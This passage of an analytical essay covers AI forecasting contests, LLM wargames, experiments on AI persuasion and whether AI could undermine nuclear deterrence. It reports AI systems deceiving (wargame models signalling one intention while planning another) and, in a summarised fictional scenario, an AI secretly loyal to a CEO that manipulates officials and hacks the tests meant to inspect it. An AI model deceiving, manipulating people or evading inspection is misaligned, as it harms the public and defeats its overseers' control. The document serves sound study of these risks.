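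The two had earlier found major methodological flaws in research on predicting civil wars, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Prospect reports that they expect AI to remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events, such as revolutions.

### The contests of 2026

The prediction was holding up in February 2026, when the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. It projected that AI might overtake its wider community of forecasters by April and the professionals by mid-2027.

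The gap closed quickly, and in July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the continually updated test ForecastBench, announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* explains that parity here means a difference too small to detect statistically.

On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants forecast things such as the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Entrants scored higher the closer their forecasts were to the truth and the longer they stayed close. The Hindustan Times reported the order of finish but not the scores, so the winner's margin may have been small.

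The human entrants competed for a share of $5,000 and were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The scoring probably also helps programs, because they can update every forecast every day and most people don't have time to. Even before the cup ended, Telling the Future compared such contests to exhibition matches. Its author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that competed in the cup, so he had good reason to present them as more significant than that.

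These results do not quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor. AI matched people but did not outperform them, and the cup did not pit AI against trained teams with tools of their own. Parity is also what we would expect if people were near the limit, since AI would catch up and then stop improving. The next year or two should be more informative, because if AI scores keep improving well past those of the best human teams, people were not near the limit. But in April 2025 few people expected AI to draw level so soon, and their prediction looks much riskier now than it did then.

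### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program that takes them through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one, built by the company FutureSearch, whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three assistant programs and read 16 websites. After five minutes it put the chance at 7%. Preseen's system has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

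AI forecasters can practise on the past. A company gives its AI only the information available on some earlier date, asks it what will happen next and compares the answer with what happened. It can then change the instructions, clear the AI's memory and ask again. This is probably the closest forecasting comes to self-play. People cannot practise this way because they cannot forget what they know.

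Forecasting programs are cheap to build and run, which makes a lead hard to keep. Jeffrey Liang, the Texan who built the winning program, estimates he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, general models such as ChatGPT are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters.

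Forecasts can make money. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but we hear much less about people who tried something similar and lost their money. FutureSearch has gained 6% on $100,000 on Kalshi since June. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's other founder said AI would soon dominate such markets. Once it does, the programs will mostly be betting against each other, and the easy profits should disappear.

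### From forecasts to plans

A strategist needs to predict what would happen if they took a particular action, such as whether a blockade would make an enemy negotiate or attack. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional forecasts about a year ago, AI did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement, but think AI is still behind the best human forecasters.

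Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. War is more likely in years when a country mobilises its army, but countries often mobilise because they already expect a war, so a ruler cannot learn from the forecast whether mobilising would cause one. A forecaster could try to separate cause from coincidence by considering many circumstances at once. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but manageable for an AI. At least one company does something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

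Practice on past events can show whether a program would have foreseen a war, but not whether a better offer would have prevented it, because each event happened only once.

The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on as many times as they like, so they can measure directly what that decision causes. These experiments should show how much worse AI is at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones, but they cannot provide facts about real governments.

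Contests are also a poor test of skill at forecasting rare events. Suppose each of 100 countries has a 1% chance of a revolution this year, and it happens in one of them. A forecaster who says 1% for every country has an average squared error of 0.0099, while one who says 100% for the right country and 0% for the rest has an error of zero. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, so the first two forecasters look almost equally good, even though a foreign ministry would find the second far more useful.

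Anyone seeking a decisive advantage through AI would also want to forecast AI itself. Human and AI forecasters have both been unusually bad at this, underestimating progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, shortly before the reports about OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes problem, the best forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Clay Institute's prize problems that year.

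### Wargames played by AI

Armies have used wargames for two centuries to explore situations they cannot test in reality, and researchers now have language models play them. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. The models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed, and sometimes signalled one intention while planning another.

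Such games are easy to repeat, and they show how a particular model behaves when told it is running a nuclear state, which should matter to any government thinking of taking a model's advice. They are poor evidence of which strategy would win a real war, because a model also plays the enemy and the designer's rules decide what each move achieves. AlphaZero practised under the exact rules of the games it had to win, but a wargame's rules are somebody's theory of war. An AI that practised on them ten million times would become extremely good at the wargame, but that skill might not carry over to a real war.

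In 2024, Max Lamparth of Stanford and his colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to more than a hundred national security experts, and to language models simulating teams of such experts. The people and the models chose broadly similar responses but differed considerably in particular actions. Telling the models that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the results. A simulated enemy that behaves the same whoever is in charge would be of little use to a planner who has to deal with a particular ruler, though newer models may be better at reflecting differences between people.

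### The conquest of Mexico

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2020 that a small group can take over a large society without an overwhelming technological advantage. One of his examples was the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. His men had steel, horses and guns. They also had the experience Spaniards had gained from a generation of conquering Caribbean islands, while the Aztecs had never dealt with Europeans.

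Readers discussed the same example on Grace's page about decisive advantages. Some objected that disease was a major cause of the Aztecs' defeat and that their local enemies had joined Cortés in large numbers. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would find human allies too, perhaps as an adviser to one side in a world war.

That is a fair reply, but it means strategy explains less of the conquest. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then struck the city and killed the new emperor. Cortés returned with Spanish reinforcements and tens of thousands of allies, many from Tlaxcala, which had long been at war with the Aztecs. Holding that alliance together took great skill, and a worse diplomat would probably have failed, but no one can know whether Cortés would have won without the smallpox.

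Other Spaniards with similar weapons did much worse. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, where he found no allies comparable to Cortés's, and only four of the men survived.

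## Persuasion: experiments with people as the apparatus

Cortés took the Aztec capital largely with other people's soldiers. An actor who wanted power without building weapons would similarly have to get voters, officials or officers to act on its behalf. Bostrom called this ability social manipulation. Practising it requires human subjects, who read at their own speed, expect to be paid and sometimes quit before finishing.

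### How researchers measure persuasion

To find out whether a conversation changes minds, researchers usually run a randomised experiment:

1. They ask each person how strongly they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns people to groups at random. One group has the persuasive conversation. The control group chats about something unrelated.
3. Everyone answers the same question again. Answers drift for all sorts of reasons, but they should drift equally in both groups, so any gap between the two averages beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the conversation.
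4. Weeks or months later, the researchers ask once more to see how much of the effect is left.

People's opinions vary so much that small effects are hard to see. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers are spread, and δ is the effect the researchers hope to detect. The other two numbers come from convention. They give an experiment a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ. If σ is 25 points and δ is 1 point, each group needs 9,800 people. An effect of half a point takes 39,200 in each group, because halving δ quadruples n, and a tenth of a point takes 980,000.

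A better design can reduce these numbers. If people's first answers predict their second ones with a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first answers cuts the required sample from 9,800 to about 3,500. An AI could no doubt find other ways to reduce it. Given enough volunteers, it could also run all the conversations at once, but it would still have to wait ten months to learn whether an effect lasts that long.

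Collecting 18,978 conversations for the biggest contest between AI and human persuaders took about seven months, whereas AlphaZero played that many games of chess against itself in 14 seconds.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The team varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive:

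| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power used in training | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the computing power | 3.2 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
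| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be about the same size, but they differed in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves in conversation. This difference affected persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in computing power was predicted to.

The effect of size matters most for a decisive advantage, because a leader's rivals will have good AI too. On this trend, a model trained with 1,000 times as much computing power as its rival would shift opinion by about five points more. Among the commercial models, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. A much more capable AI might discover a method that breaks the trend, but there is no sign of one in these experiments.

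Rivals could also catch up cheaply. The team trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the listener. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made a small, freely available model as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. At nine minutes each, the earlier conversations took about 8,400 hours of people's time. At £12 an hour, that would cost around £100,000, which many political parties could afford.

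Models were most persuasive when told to provide plenty of facts and evidence. They did worse than with the basic instruction when told to appeal to the listener's moral values or to use deep canvassing, a method campaigners have used to change minds on the doorstep. Across the instructions, each extra fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

More claims also meant more mistakes. The fact-checking system rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use information. The most persuasive combination of methods shifted opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods do not seem to have helped, since one model became less accurate and no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. An honest persuader may therefore be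 at little disadvantage if it can find enough true claims to make.

### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against people with a record of persuading others. Across four experiments, 6,923 people typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or a program. Three of the experiments concerned ten positions on British policy, and gave these results relative to a control group:

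| Persuader | Number | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | 12.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions to argue, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none beat the AI average.

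The coaching gave the debaters eight hours with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have said instead. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. Their average rose by one point, which could easily be due to chance.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Volume is therefore the most likely explanation for the lead, and there is little sign that the AI had unusual insight into people. But the restriction changed length,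 speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The human persuaders also could not type while waiting for a reply, and the website blocked copying and pasting. The block was needed to keep AI-written text out of human messages, but if speed is most of the AI's advantage, a debater who could paste prepared paragraphs might have closed part of the gap.

The comparison covers only typed conversation between strangers. Salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than debaters, particularly face to face, and so might a friend or a family doctor. The listeners were paid volunteers who had agreed to a political conversation. Each conversation had only one persuader, whereas in an election campaign someone is usually arguing the other side.

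Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026 the team questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Although the two results come from different models and issues, they suggest that opinions slip back quickly at first and that a small part of the change then persists.

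### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers raised money for the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. After the conversation, each of 2,888 participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave under 7 pence more.

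This result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest, though giving a few pence to charity is a mild example of acting against one's interest. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what people gave.

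In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing a petition is free but requires a name and e-mail address. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

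The methods that changed opinions most were not especially good at getting signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and method in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05, or practically none. Of the eight methods in the second experiment, arguing from facts about the issue raised signatures least, by 16.2 points, though it was one of the best ways to change opinions. A combination of all the methods raised them most, by 23.7 points.

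Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. AI seems to be good at getting supporters to act, which may be more useful to a politician than converting opponents, but is less useful to an actor whose aims hardly anybody shares.

### Voters who never signed up for a study

Campaigns have tested persuasion on real voters for decades, with discouraging results. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments on American campaigns with nine new ones. Its best estimate is that contact and advertising have zero effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election. Effects appeared in only two rare situations. In one, a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the other side spent heavily on finding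 persuadable voters. In the other, a campaign contacted people long before election day and measured the effect at once, but that effect faded.

Although these experiments didn't involve chatbots, they show how much harder persuasion becomes when people already know which party they prefer or aren't paid to listen.

AI also moves people less on candidates than on policies. In an experiment two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AIhub. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this kind of shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The participants had volunteered for a study, so this was not a field experiment either.

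The closest thing to a field test of AI persuasion may be an unpublished experiment from 2024 and 2025, in which researchers secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where users mark the replies that change their minds. They claimed in a draft that the AI was far more persuasive than people, but gave up publication after the forum's moderators and users protested that nobody had asked for their consent. Campaigns reportedly now use AI to exchange text messages with voters, but there still seems to be no published experiment that measures how those messages affect votes.

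Getting people to listen may be the hardest part. Zhongren Chen of Yale and colleagues studied this alongside persuasion, and PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* reports that chatbots' influence is substantially limited because it is difficult to draw large numbers of people into political conversations with them. Ben Tappin, who worked on all three of the Hackenburg studies, argues more generally in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that a message's effect on a whole population depends on how many people it reaches as well as how far it moves each of them.

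If 1% of a country's adults have a conversation with an AI that shifts their opinion by 12.9 points, the national average moves by 0.13 points. If the effect fades as it did in the follow-up, only 0.02 points of that shift remain ten months later. Doubling the AI's effect on each person would double those figures, but reaching every adult would multiply them by a hundred.

A small shift in the right district could decide a very close election, so campaigns on both sides would still want the help. The six models used to argue about British policy in these experiments came from four companies, and each side could use one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if everyone has equal access, the companies that supply the AI might gain influence instead, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. People would notice immediately if a supplier refused to serve one side.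 It would be harder to detect a model that argued slightly better for the supplier's preferred side, though the other side could ask the same model to argue both cases and test the arguments on volunteers.

Some campaigns already experiment on voters. In a summary written for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America, a political organisation linked to the trade unions, ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, concentrating on those voters gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. So experiments can help, but each campaign has new candidates and limited time to learn about them.

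### Many small nudges

A persuader may not need long conversations if it can influence people a little at a time. Alex Kastner, who contributes to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagines a superintelligence spread across the internet that nudges each person in a way suited to their emotions. In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Burtell and Woodside argue that AI might suit such work because it can draft many messages and choose the best, never gets tired, and can return to the same person as often as is useful, drawing on what it has learned from everyone else.

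Scientific American describes earlier experiments, on more than 3.5 million people, in which advertisements matched to a person's psychological profile got 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases. These gains are relative, so if two people in 10,000 would have bought the product anyway, a 50% increase means one more buyer. In the 2025 chatbot experiments, tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point, perhaps because a chatbot already adapts to what the person says.

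Whether small nudges add up depends on how quickly they fade. Let each weekly nudge move opinion by d points, and let a fraction f of the accumulated shift survive from one week to the next. After many weeks the total levels off at

d / (1 − f)

With d = 0.1 and f = 0.9, the total shift never exceeds one point, however long the campaign lasts. With f = 0.99, the limit is ten points, which could greatly change a country's politics. The formula also assumes that the twentieth nudge works as well as the first.

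Nobody knows the right value of f, and ordinary experiments may never determine it. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that a short article or video from a partisan news outlet could still affect opinions a week later. They also wanted to test whether a second article added to the effect of the first, but concluded that a reliable test would need an unrealistic number of people. They started with 7,393, and only 61% were still taking part in the third round. By the earlier formula, detecting an added effect of half a point would require 39,200 people in each group at the end. At that dropout rate, the researchers would have to recruit about 64,000 for each group.

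A social network with hundreds of millions of users could run such an experiment without recruiting anybody. This is probably the strongest argument for a lasting lead in persuasion, because a rival can copy a chatbot much more easily than it can gain a billion users. But a network mostly records what people click on and post, and the petition experiments show that one kind of response can be a poor predictor of another. The operator would also have to keep a very large experiment secret from its own staff.

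Repetition can also backfire. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Those who distrusted scientific authority found the messages increasingly tiring and became less likely to support action, while those who trusted it became more supportive. An AI could watch for such reactions and stop in time, but it might most need to persuade the people most likely to resist.

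### A few people in the right positions

An actor seeking control of a government might concentrate on the few people who make its decisions rather than on the public. A small group can be easy to sway. Suppose a committee has nine members who decide independently, each with a 40% chance of backing a proposal. The proposal has a 27% chance of getting a majority. If a persuader raises each member's chance by 13 percentage points, that rises to 57%. These numbers are invented, and a 13-point shift in a survey answer is not the same as one in the chance of a vote, but the same modest effect clearly achieves more in a committee than in a nation.

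*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a story by the AI Futures Project, follows the head of a leading AI company who secretly makes its systems loyal to him. When the government sets up a committee to oversee the company, the AI talks ambitious members out of seizing more power. It then helps persuade the government to merge rival projects into his. It writes his speeches, quietly spoils his opponents' plans and promotes favourable stories about him on social media. By the end, the president is a figurehead. The group's members put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself does not take over.

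Kastner, who wrote the story, thinks the AI might not need to be superhuman at politics. It might be enough for it to be as good as the best human politicians, know what everybody involved wants, and influence them all in a coordinated way. A reader commenting under *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is more sceptical, and guesses with low confidence that subtle manipulation would raise the odds of success no more than tenfold. If the odds were one to 1,000 without it, they would be at most one to 100 with it.

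No experiment comes close to settling this. There is only one president, so an attacker has no control group, and a failed attempt at manipulation may put the president on guard. An attacker could rehearse on an AI imitation of the president, but language models have so far been poor at simulating how one leader would behave differently from another. Officials also know more about their work than most survey volunteers do, but knowledge seems to help people resist persuasion only slightly. In the contests with human persuaders, AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

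An AI that a minister has consulted every day for a year would have advantages that the chatbots in the experiments lacked. It would have earned some trust, it would know the minister's worries, and often nobody else would be in the conversation. A defence is to take advice from people and from AI systems made by competing companies as well. That works only if the minister asks them and the other systems are good enough to spot what is wrong with the first AI's advice.

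In at least one case, persuading a single man mattered enormously. In November 1932, the Nazi party's share of the German vote fell to 33%, and President Paul von Hindenburg was still refusing to make Adolf Hitler chancellor. A few people around the president, above all the former chancellor Franz von Papen, persuaded him to change his mind, and he appointed Hitler in January. But Hitler already led the largest party in parliament and had hundreds of thousands of stormtroopers. Over the following months, he used emergency decrees, mass arrests and violence to turn the office into a dictatorship. Papen had expected to control Hitler but soon lost his own influence.

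The AI Futures Project's story also depends on more than persuasion. The chief executive in it starts out rich, famous and well connected, which Kastner says is important. His company leads its American rivals by three to six months, and its AI defeats the rivals' attempts to inspect it, partly by hacking the tests. The AI also runs robot factories and hides flaws in the software of the army's autonomous weapons. He still gains control of only one country by these means. China keeps its own, weaker superintelligence, and its diplomats come to him to negotiate a division of the world.

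## Whether software could disarm a nuclear power

Nuclear weapons could give a real country the bargaining power that China has in the AI Futures Project's story. A state that can still destroy its enemy's cities after suffering a nuclear attack does not have to obey that enemy, no matter how far behind it is in software.

### Why retaliation is the hardest test

Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. It depends less on how many weapons a state owns than on how many would survive the attack. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that can be hidden. One submarine can hold as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that destroys everything else but misses a single submarine could still lose most of its large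 cities.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed AI and nuclear deterrence in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They said that the side that cares more and will run greater risks wins a dispute between nuclear powers, and that it need not be the richer side. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues that matter most to Russia. The United States and South Korea together have 1,000 times North Korea's wealth and can't make it do much either.

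*Superintelligence Strategy* therefore distinguishes two kinds of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue others while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact, and a "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance as well. Only a strategic monopoly fits Bostrom's idea of a decisive advantage.

Lalwani lists three ways to prevent a second strike. The attacker can destroy the whole arsenal in a "splendid first strike", stop the order to retaliate from getting through, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Only blocking the order looks possible with software alone.

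### The case that AI could do it

Govind Pimpale's criterion for a decisive advantage requires the power to stop everyone else's weapons development. He thinks a large AI lead could bring all three within reach. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he says that arsenals have been safe because disarming them costs too much, and that no law of physics protects them. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the advantage shifts to the defender.

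He names six things that an attacker would have to achieve together. Sorting them by what they need shows how far code alone could go:

| Requirement | What analysis or code might contribute | What somebody must still build |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a launch on warning | Confusion or delay in the warning system | Fast-arriving weapons |
| Find and destroy submarines | Better use of sensor data | Satellites, underwater drones, weapons |
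| Find and destroy mobile launchers | Faster searches of satellite images | More satellites, weapons |
| Destroy silos | Very little, since their positions are known | Accurate missiles |
| Stop surviving missiles | Better tracking, and telling warheads from decoys | Interceptors in very large numbers |
| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Arguments, perhaps | Weapons precise enough to kill far fewer civilians |

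Pimpale acknowledges that every row needs hardware, but argues that AI would make the hardware cheap by doing most of the office work that goes into it.

He supports this with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21–22%. Most of that is desk work. The other 31–51% pays for welders, technicians, materials and components, along with some engineers. If AI made the first two categories free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For the tenfold fall that Pimpale has in mind, the last category would also have to shrink by two-thirds to four-fifths. He thinks much of it could, because some satellite instruments that sell for over $100,000 contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But part of that price pays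 for testing, which people would still have to do.

Missile defence would also require far more interceptors than the United States has. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, that the country has 44, each with a 55% chance of a hit, so they would stop about 24 missiles if each went after a different one. He envisages roughly 100,000 interceptors in orbit. He also concedes that even with an infinitely capable AI, the work would eventually become "experiment-limited", waiting for people to run tests and report the results.

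Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to build all this. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. A rival seven months behind would match the AI the leader started with long before the interceptors were in place, so his scenario needs a much longer lead, held for years. He thinks the gap may widen as AI helps to develop the next AI, but that depends on the returns to AI research, which are uncertain.

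### Submarines, trucks and sealed letters

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Winter-Levy notes that the search covers tens of millions of square miles, that seawater blocks radar, and that modern submarines are quiet enough to collide with each other by accident. AI could combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor, but someone would have to put the sensors in the sea, some of them where the other side can remove them. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that enough sensors to follow these submarines would require progress in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

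Recent studies mostly agree with the doubters. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic methods and AI. He found that only AI helps, by picking out a submarine's sound from recordings of the sea, and that the gains so far are gradual. His finding on satellites contradicts Pimpale, who relies heavily on them. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because new sensors are easier to install and maintain near home. Russia and China keep their missile submarines close to their own coasts, where better sensors would help them detect forces hunting the submarines.

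Warming seas may make submarines harder to detect. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that the warming will shorten the range at which sonar can detect them in most of the areas it studied.

These forecasts have two weaknesses. Sanchez had to work from unclassified research, according to a seminar summary from the MIT Laboratory for Nuclear Security and Policy, and navies don't publish their best results. A forecast in decades could also be wrong if AI speeds up the research. At ten times the present pace, ten years of sensor research would equal a century of research at today's pace, but sensors also need testing at sea, which AI will speed up much less.

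Cote (2019) writes that American missile submarines stayed hidden during the Cold War but Soviet ones did not. Soviet submarines were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, where the US Navy had lined the seabed with microphones. Pimpale says the Americans could follow almost all of them by the 1980s. Winter-Levy accepts that the Americans were good at this, but never good enough for a splendid first strike. Either way, their advantage came from instruments as well as clever analysis.

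Mobile launchers are a better target for software. The United States probably already has more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, so an AI could find launchers in data already collected. Unlike a fleet of new satellites, this improvement would be invisible to the rival. But the rival can respond cheaply and without good AI, by hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks, or driving the real ones faster. As Horowitz points out, the attacker must also get the information to its weapons before the launchers move again. It must do this for all the launchers at about the same time.

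Attacking the command system is the way to disarm a nuclear power that relies most on software. Winter-Levy thinks cyber operations are the most plausible way AI might threaten such a system, and also the most uncertain. The American command system alone includes more than 150 separate systems, and nuclear states use different software and frequencies so that one failure does not bring down the rest. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground.

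Cutting leaders off from their nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. Every British missile submarine carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have told the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. Hackers couldn't alter the letter, which is kept in a safe, and cutting off all communication might lead the commander to open it. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter to pass on authority to launch if its leaders did not respond, although experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

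The attacker cannot rehearse any of this properly. Whoever made Stuxnet probably had real centrifuges to practise on, but an attacker cannot get a rival's command network for practice. A trial on the live network could look like the start of a war, and a trial on a copy is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of some of the best-guarded secrets in the world. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current simulation captures how the whole American system would behave in a real crisis. A country with that problem will also struggle to simulate an enemy's system.

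### The arithmetic of finding them all

Suppose a rival has 14 missile submarines, and the attacker has the same chance p of neutralising each one. If success against one tells us nothing about the others, the chance of getting all of them is p multiplied by itself 14 times, or

p¹⁴

| Chance against each submarine | Chance of getting all 14 | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
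| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

An attacker with a 95% chance of success against each submarine has a slightly worse than even chance of succeeding against all 14. To be 99% sure of succeeding against them all, it would have to fail against a given submarine no more than about once in 1,400 attempts. If the rival also has 100 truck-mounted launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance against each launcher and each submarine, its chance of succeeding against all of them is 32%.

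The formula assumes that the 14 outcomes are independent, but a shared software flaw could link them. Suppose all the submarines depend on the same program, and an attack on it either disables the whole fleet or does nothing. If the attack has a 95% chance of working, the attacker has a 95% chance of disabling all 14, compared with 49% for 14 independent attacks with the same odds. This is the best argument that a software attack could succeed where hunting submarines one by one would fail.

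A shared flaw also means that the attack fails completely or not at all. In both cases an average of 0.7 submarines survive, but with the shared flaw there is a 5% chance that all 14 do. The attacker cannot check the 95% beforehand, because the rival may have recently patched the program or some submarines may use an older version. If the attacker's engineers are 99% sure of their exploit but there is a 10% chance that they have misunderstood the system it runs on, they can count on only about an 89% chance of success. Spying can reduce that doubt, but spies who get caught would give the rival a reason to look for the flaw.

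Some people think an attacker would not need to destroy every weapon. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing strand of American policy, called damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI that could destroy 90% of a rival's arsenal would make American threats more believable. Most academic specialists reply that the remaining 10% would still be devastating. It is hard to call an advantage decisive if the country using it might lose several cities, though a ruler who cared little about those cities might disagree.

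Even with a perfect ability to disarm a rival, leaders would still have to decide to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to what American leaders thought the public would tolerate. Lalwani imagines a president being told that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president would have to believe this and risk the country's survival on it being true.

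Both make an exception for very rapid AI progress. They think the danger depends on whether the leading state can turn AI into a military advantage faster than rivals can adapt, and that governments should take this possibility seriously even if it is unlikely. Winter-Levy expects testing, military procedure and political hesitation to slow the leader down even then. Fear of a sudden gap could do harm before any gap appears, because a state that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack may let junior officers launch weapons or prepare to fire at the first warning.

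### Sabotaging the leader first

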